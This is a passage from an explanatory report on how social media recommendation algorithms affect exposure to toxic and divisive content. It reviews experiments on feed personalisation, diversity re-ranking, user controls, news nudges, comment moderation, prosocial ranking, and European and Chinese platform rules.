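The experiment also measured shares, not comments, so the results don't show whether people with random feeds wrote fewer toxic comments. Forwarding a post to a family WhatsApp group takes one tap and only the group sees it, while writing an insult under a video takes more effort and exposes the writer to replies, so someone might do one without the other. People might also forward a hateful post to condemn it, but likes for toxic posts followed the same pattern as shares, so condemnation is unlikely to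 explain most of the shares.

Finally, the algorithm may have helped to form the tastes that Kalra measured. The average user had joined TipTop in 2022, so had probably received personalised posts for months. If those posts led a user to like anti-Muslim jokes, Kalra's model would include this in her own taste. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X, a text platform, suggests that switching personalisation off may not undo such an effect. A better test would give new users either a random or a personalised feed from their first day, but Kalra's sample excluded anyone who joined after the experiment began.

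### How much ranking amplifies hostile content

On TipTop, 7.6% of the posts users viewed were toxic with personalised feeds and 6.5% with random ones, so personalisation raised the toxic proportion by about a sixth. For the heaviest viewers of toxic posts, it raised the proportion by half, from 7.5% to 11.4%. For the lightest, it lowered it by a quarter, from 5.7% to 4.2%. Personalisation on TipTop therefore mainly directs toxic posts towards people who have viewed them before. The random feed was based on the average user's tastes, so this comparison would miss any boost that toxic posts get in everybody's feed.

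Amplification also differs between companies. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, ran test accounts on four large platforms. Three recommended increasingly antisemitic and hateful content. The fourth, YouTube, responded to the accounts' apparent interests but largely kept such material out of its recommendations.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (August 2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, describe a different kind of amplification, in which people receive more of what they object to. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and scored posts and people on 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance. The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values.

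Replies seem to be the reason. People mostly liked posts they agreed with and often replied to posts they didn't. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*), but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. The researchers write in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East) that the clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. They think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to.

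The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the pattern, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supports that explanation. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that predicted replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry). He added that X had recently given far more weight to replies to friends and that this had greatly reduced the problem, though outsiders have yet to test that claim.

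Epstein and colleagues measured values, not toxicity, although news reports called the promoted posts "ragebait". A polite post praising tradition would count as a clash for someone who cares little for tradition. The study therefore shows that X promoted disagreement, but not that it promoted abuse.

A platform could ask users what they want instead of inferring it from their reactions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter, examined ranking based on stated preferences. It warns that some users might still choose divisive or hostile content after thinking about it, and Kalra's heaviest viewers may be among them.

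The difference between TipTop and X probably comes from how people use them. TipTop users mostly view posts and forward them to friends, so their behaviour reveals what they like. X users argue in public, and the algorithm wrongly counts some of that arguing as interest. YouTube, Douyin and Kuaishou have both silent viewers and public commenters. Because Kuaishou's ranking doesn't take the tone of comments into account, it could also show people more videos that they argue with. That would bring opponents together in the comments on the same videos, which is the opposite of a filter bubble.

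## Attempts to widen feeds and reduce hostile comments

Some remedies change which videos people see, aimed at making viewers less polarised and therefore less hostile. Others act on the comments directly and could work even if filter bubbles do not contribute to toxic speech. Researchers have tested feed changes on YouTube, TikTok and Kuaishou, but they measured viewing and attitudes, not toxic comments. The best field experiments on comments come from text platforms.

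### Re-ranking for variety

The best-known formula for adding variety at the re-ranking stage, maximal marginal relevance, comes from document search. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) gives the original version, which compares documents with a search query. For a video feed it becomes

score = λ × predicted engagement − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest video already chosen

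where λ is between 0 and 1, and a λ of 1 ignores similarity altogether. The system fills the first place, recalculates the scores, fills the second place and so on. Many later methods have the same basic form, according to *Re-ranking Based Diversification* (2019).

Suppose that λ is 0.7 and three videos are competing for two places. Video A attacks a politician, B is another attack on him, and C defends him. Their predicted engagement is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. These numbers are invented, as are the similarities below. A takes the first place, because there is nothing yet to compare it with. The second place depends on what the system means by "similar":

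| | Similarity to A by viewpoint | Score | Similarity to A by topic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (second attack) | 0.9 | 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 | 0.9 | 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 |
| C (defence) | 0.1 | 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.42 − 0.27 = 0.15 |

If the system compares viewpoints, the defence ranks second. If it compares topics, the defence gets the same penalty as the second attack and ranks below it. A cooking video with predicted engagement of only 0.51 would rank above both. A re-ranker can therefore make a feed more varied and still leave out the other side's views.

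Choosing C over B lowers predicted engagement by 0.25. The actual loss may be smaller, since the prediction for B does not account for the viewer having just seen a very similar video.

YouTube has tested a method that also accounts for what a viewer is in the mood for. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that first estimates the chance that she wants a channel she has never watched instead of a familiar one. After filling the first place, the system updates this estimate as if she had rejected that video. Suppose the chance that she wants a new channel is 60%. In that mood she would enjoy half the videos from new channels, and otherwise she would reject them all. If she rejects one, the chance that she wanted a new channel falls to 0.3/0.7, or 43%, so a familiar channel is more likely to get the next place.

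In a live test, the method raised the number of daily users by 0.05% and YouTube's measure of enjoyment by 0.09%. People also watched a wider range of topics. As the engineers strengthened the method, variety kept rising and relevance kept falling, but the gain in daily users peaked at a middle setting. A company that wants daily users would choose that setting, even if public debate would benefit from more variety. New channels can have the same opinions as old ones, so the test doesn't show whether people saw more opposing views.

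Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ConAlign*, describe how Kuaishou changed what its ranking model learns from. The app occasionally inserts a random video at a random position in the feed. The algorithm did not choose these videos, so people's reactions to them are useful for training a second model, which produces the final ranking scores. In a test on 10% of traffic, the change barely widened users' interests. The number of categories in which a user showed a solid interest rose by 0.097%, or about one extra interest for every 50 people with 20 interests each. Watch time did not change significantly. The engineers present the result as a success because more people came back to the app.

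Larger changes to recommendations may reduce engagement more. *WatchLens* (2026) reports a small trial of the list of videos that people see beside the one they are watching. People stayed longer when the list came from the current video's category than when it was split evenly across five categories. With the varied list, they returned to the main feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate.

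### Whether "Not interested" buttons work

Viewers can also try to change their own feeds. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested ways to do this with automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or the political left, and then tried one method of removing that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average. Disliking videos, deleting them from the watch history and watching neutral news worked less well. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic's share of the recommendations beside a playing video.

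However, 44% of the 300 American users surveyed did not know about the button. Those who did rated it 3.42 out of 5 for effectiveness, below "Don't recommend channel". An earlier field study by Mozilla, summarised by Liu and colleagues, also found that "Don't recommend channel" worked best for real users, and that users generally thought YouTube's controls were ineffective. Real people may keep watching videos like the ones they reject, whereas the automated accounts only clicked the button.

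TikTok's "Not interested" button also works, but it is hard to find because users have to press and hold on a video or open the "Share" menu. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) trained accounts in the mobile app, made copies with identical viewing histories, and then treated each copy differently. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history, even though these copies watched each cooking video before rejecting it.

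The researchers then had some accounts stop rejecting a topic and start watching it again. When the accounts had rejected topics by skipping videos, cooking came back in all five runs, fitness in four and sports betting in two. Cooking and fitness came back less often when the accounts had used "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues call a topic's return a relapse. It could be a serious problem for someone trying to give up gambling, but it is what the feed should do for someone whose interests have changed back. The audit did not cover political videos.

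A reset clears the viewing history that the recommendation system uses, and TikTok already lets users refresh their feeds. The Integrity Institute's *Filter Bubbles* proposes regular resets for everyone but cites no tests. In the two-topic feedback loop described earlier, a reset would return the feed to an even split, but one topic would fill 77% of it again after three rounds. Resets therefore only delay the narrowing unless the ranking rule also changes.

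All these controls depend on people wanting a different feed. Someone who enjoys hearing only her own side might use "Not interested" to remove the few remaining videos from the other side. In their survey of ideological isolation, Wang and colleagues report that controls can make people more aware of filter bubbles and reduce extremity, but have mixed effects on political diversity.

### Adding news to people's viewing histories

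Software can also change a viewing history without effort from the viewer. In 2022, Haroon and colleagues built a tool that plays videos in the background to balance YouTube's recommendations, though they found the recommendations harder to balance for right-leaning users. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, tested a simpler version on real people. They recruited 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week and asked them to keep a browser extension installed for four weeks.

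The first week was a baseline. During the next two, the extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes for one group while their browsers were open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel, all with high ratings for reliability. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough videos. These are the average shares of news among the videos that YouTube recommended and that people watched:

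| Group | Recommended, week 1 | Recommended, weeks 2–3 | Watched, week 1 | Watched, weeks 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden news videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Banner | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Control | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

The hidden videos led people to watch about one more news video per active day. A week after the hidden videos stopped, these people were still watching more news than the control group. The banner had no significant effect, perhaps because most people already agreed that news was important. Only 12.7% of those who saw the banner clicked its button.

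The news and political videos recommended to very conservative participants also became less right-leaning. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), their average slant moved from +0.35 before the intervention to +0.24 afterwards. The average slant of those the participants watched moved from +0.59 to +0.46. They still chose videos well to the right of those on offer, as the people in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study did. Some participants had dropped out by the final week, so the later figures are less certain.

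The intervention led people to watch more news without reducing the time they spent on YouTube or the number of videos they watched. But it had no effect on how many political videos they watched from non-news channels, such as those of partisan commentators. These videos are the most likely to contain abuse of political opponents.

Watching more news had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, support for democratic norms or the other attitudes in the survey. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on viewing because the researchers compared people by how much news they had watched, which participants partly chose for themselves, instead of simply comparing the randomly assigned groups. Two weeks may also be too short for attitudes to change.

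*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used this experiment to check a simulation in which language models play the users. Each percentage point of news added to recommendations raised news's share of real people's viewing by 1.36 points, and its share of simulated users' engagement by about 1.1 to 1.3 points. Such simulations could help researchers decide which ideas to test in month-long trials. They would still need separate checks on toxicity, because simulated users may match people's news consumption without matching their hostility.

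### When variety brings opponents together

A wider feed could increase toxic comments by sending people to videos where they meet political opponents. On right-leaning videos in the YouTube data that Wu and Resnick collected, 10.18% of conservatives' replies to each other were toxic, compared with 17.15% of their replies to liberals. If a more varied audience raised the share of conservatives' replies that go to liberals from 10% to 30%, and the two rates stayed the same, the toxic share of all their replies would rise from 10.9% to 12.3%. People might also become more polite as they get used to each other, but the nudge experiment did not examine comments, so it can't show which effect is larger.

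This risk depends on what a platform adds to people's feeds. The extension added reliable news rather than the other side's angriest commentators. In Bail and colleagues' experiment on Twitter, Republicans moved slightly further right after a month of messages from prominent liberals, which is a reason to be careful about adding partisan voices. Adding cooking videos is less risky but does little to help people understand their opponents.

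Another objection is paternalism, since someone must decide what counts as a healthy feed. Yu and colleagues compare a feed that follows every preference to a diet of ice cream and cake. They argue that making reliable news easier to find is uncontroversial as long as platforms do not ban or demote other news. The comparison works better for a platform that gives users a choice than for the method they tested, which altered viewing histories in the background. Their participants had agreed to take part in a study, which ordinary users would not have done.

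### Warnings, filters and slow mode

YouTube and TikTok ask some users to reconsider before they post a comment that software flags as potentially offensive. The best evidence on such warnings comes from Twitter, a text platform. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico report a randomised experiment in which users who received warnings posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who did not. The effect is modest, but a mistaken warning delays the writer only briefly, because she can still post the comment.

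Filtering out the wrong comments is more serious. YouTube lets channel owners hold comments for review, block words of their choice and hide comments from particular users. A creator who blocks the word "gay" to stop abuse also blocks comments from gay viewers about their own lives. Automatic scorers can make the same kind of error on a larger scale, as Perspective did with African-American English. Creators can also use filters to remove polite criticism, which would make their comment sections friendlier but also more like echo chambers.

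Filters may still reduce hostility by removing insults that others would copy or answer. The browser extension did this on Facebook and Twitter, though engagement fell slightly.

Slow mode makes people wait between messages, for example 30 seconds. In their Bilibili study, Wang and colleagues recommend it for widely viewed videos whose audience is growing fast. When comments exceed a set rate, Bilibili could switch on slow mode and use toxicity detection to limit messages. For videos with loyal audiences, the researchers instead suggest rewards such as contributor badges.

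The study offers little support for this plan. The researchers recorded each video's view count but not how quickly it gained views, and toxicity did not differ significantly between groups of videos. They also did not test slow mode. Slow mode delays friendly messages as much as hostile ones, so it could reduce the number of toxic comments without changing their share. It would be particularly awkward for danmaku, because a viewer who has to wait 30 seconds to comment can no longer react to a scene as it plays.

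The idea may still be right, because Avalle and colleagues found that toxicity on several platforms was usually higher when commenting was busiest. Commenting activity is closer than total views to what Wang and colleagues have in mind. Bilibili could test the plan by switching on slow mode for a random half of the videos that pass the threshold. It would need to count toxic messages before moderators delete any, and compare both their number per thousand views and their share of all messages.

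### Changing the order of posts and comments

Down-ranking makes a hostile comment harder to find without deleting it, so a comment wrongly scored as hostile can still reach some readers. In the largest test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Jonathan Stray and colleagues changed what 9,386 Americans saw on three text platforms (Facebook, X and Reddit) on their computers for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own.

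One of the five rankings moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and down if they contained insults or moral outrage. Another added news from reliable outlets with a range of political views. Only these two significantly reduced affective polarisation when the researchers analysed each ranking separately. Across all five, the average reduction was 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th.

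The YouTube experiment might have found no change in attitudes because it had too few participants to detect an effect of this size. With 430 people in the group that received hidden news videos and 336 in the control group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, roughly seven times this effect.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so the claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement" fits the active-time results only on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking that demoted toxic text also changed the order of posts, so the experiment can't show what changing only the comments would do. On YouTube, changing only the comments could be easier because it would leave the choice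 of videos alone.

### European and Chinese rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and TikTok. At least once a year, Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public debate and people's mental well-being. They must also consider how their recommendation systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Neither article sets a minimum level of diversity for feeds or requires platforms to delete comments that are rude but legal.

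Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. In 2023 TikTok began to let European users switch to a feed of videos that are popular locally and around the world. Such a feed is not necessarily balanced or polite, since it could favour videos that became popular because people argued about them. Kalra's experiment in India suggests that people who normally see few toxic posts could see more of them without personalisation. The option affects only people who find and choose it.

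The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over whether its design encourages addiction and "rabbit hole effects". In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The case could change the feed, but it concerns compulsive use rather than polarisation or toxic comments.

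China's Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, which took effect in March 2022, deal with variety more directly. Article 12 encourages platforms to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content, as a re-ranker does. Article 17 requires them to let users switch off recommendations or choose ones that do not target their personal characteristics. Platforms must also let users select or delete the tags that describe their interests.

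In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies began a campaign against harmful uses of algorithms. Information cocoons were one of its main targets, and platforms were told to stop pushing highly similar content and to make their recommendations more varied. In 2025 Douyin opened a website that explains how its recommendations work. This may help users understand their feeds, but it does not in itself make those feeds more varied. To judge the campaign, outsiders would need to compare what similar users saw before and after it.

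Chinese regulators also mean something different by variety. Article 6 of the same provisions requires platforms to uphold "mainstream" values, so a Douyin feed could satisfy the regulators by adding cooking and history to fishing and basketball, without including any opposing political views.
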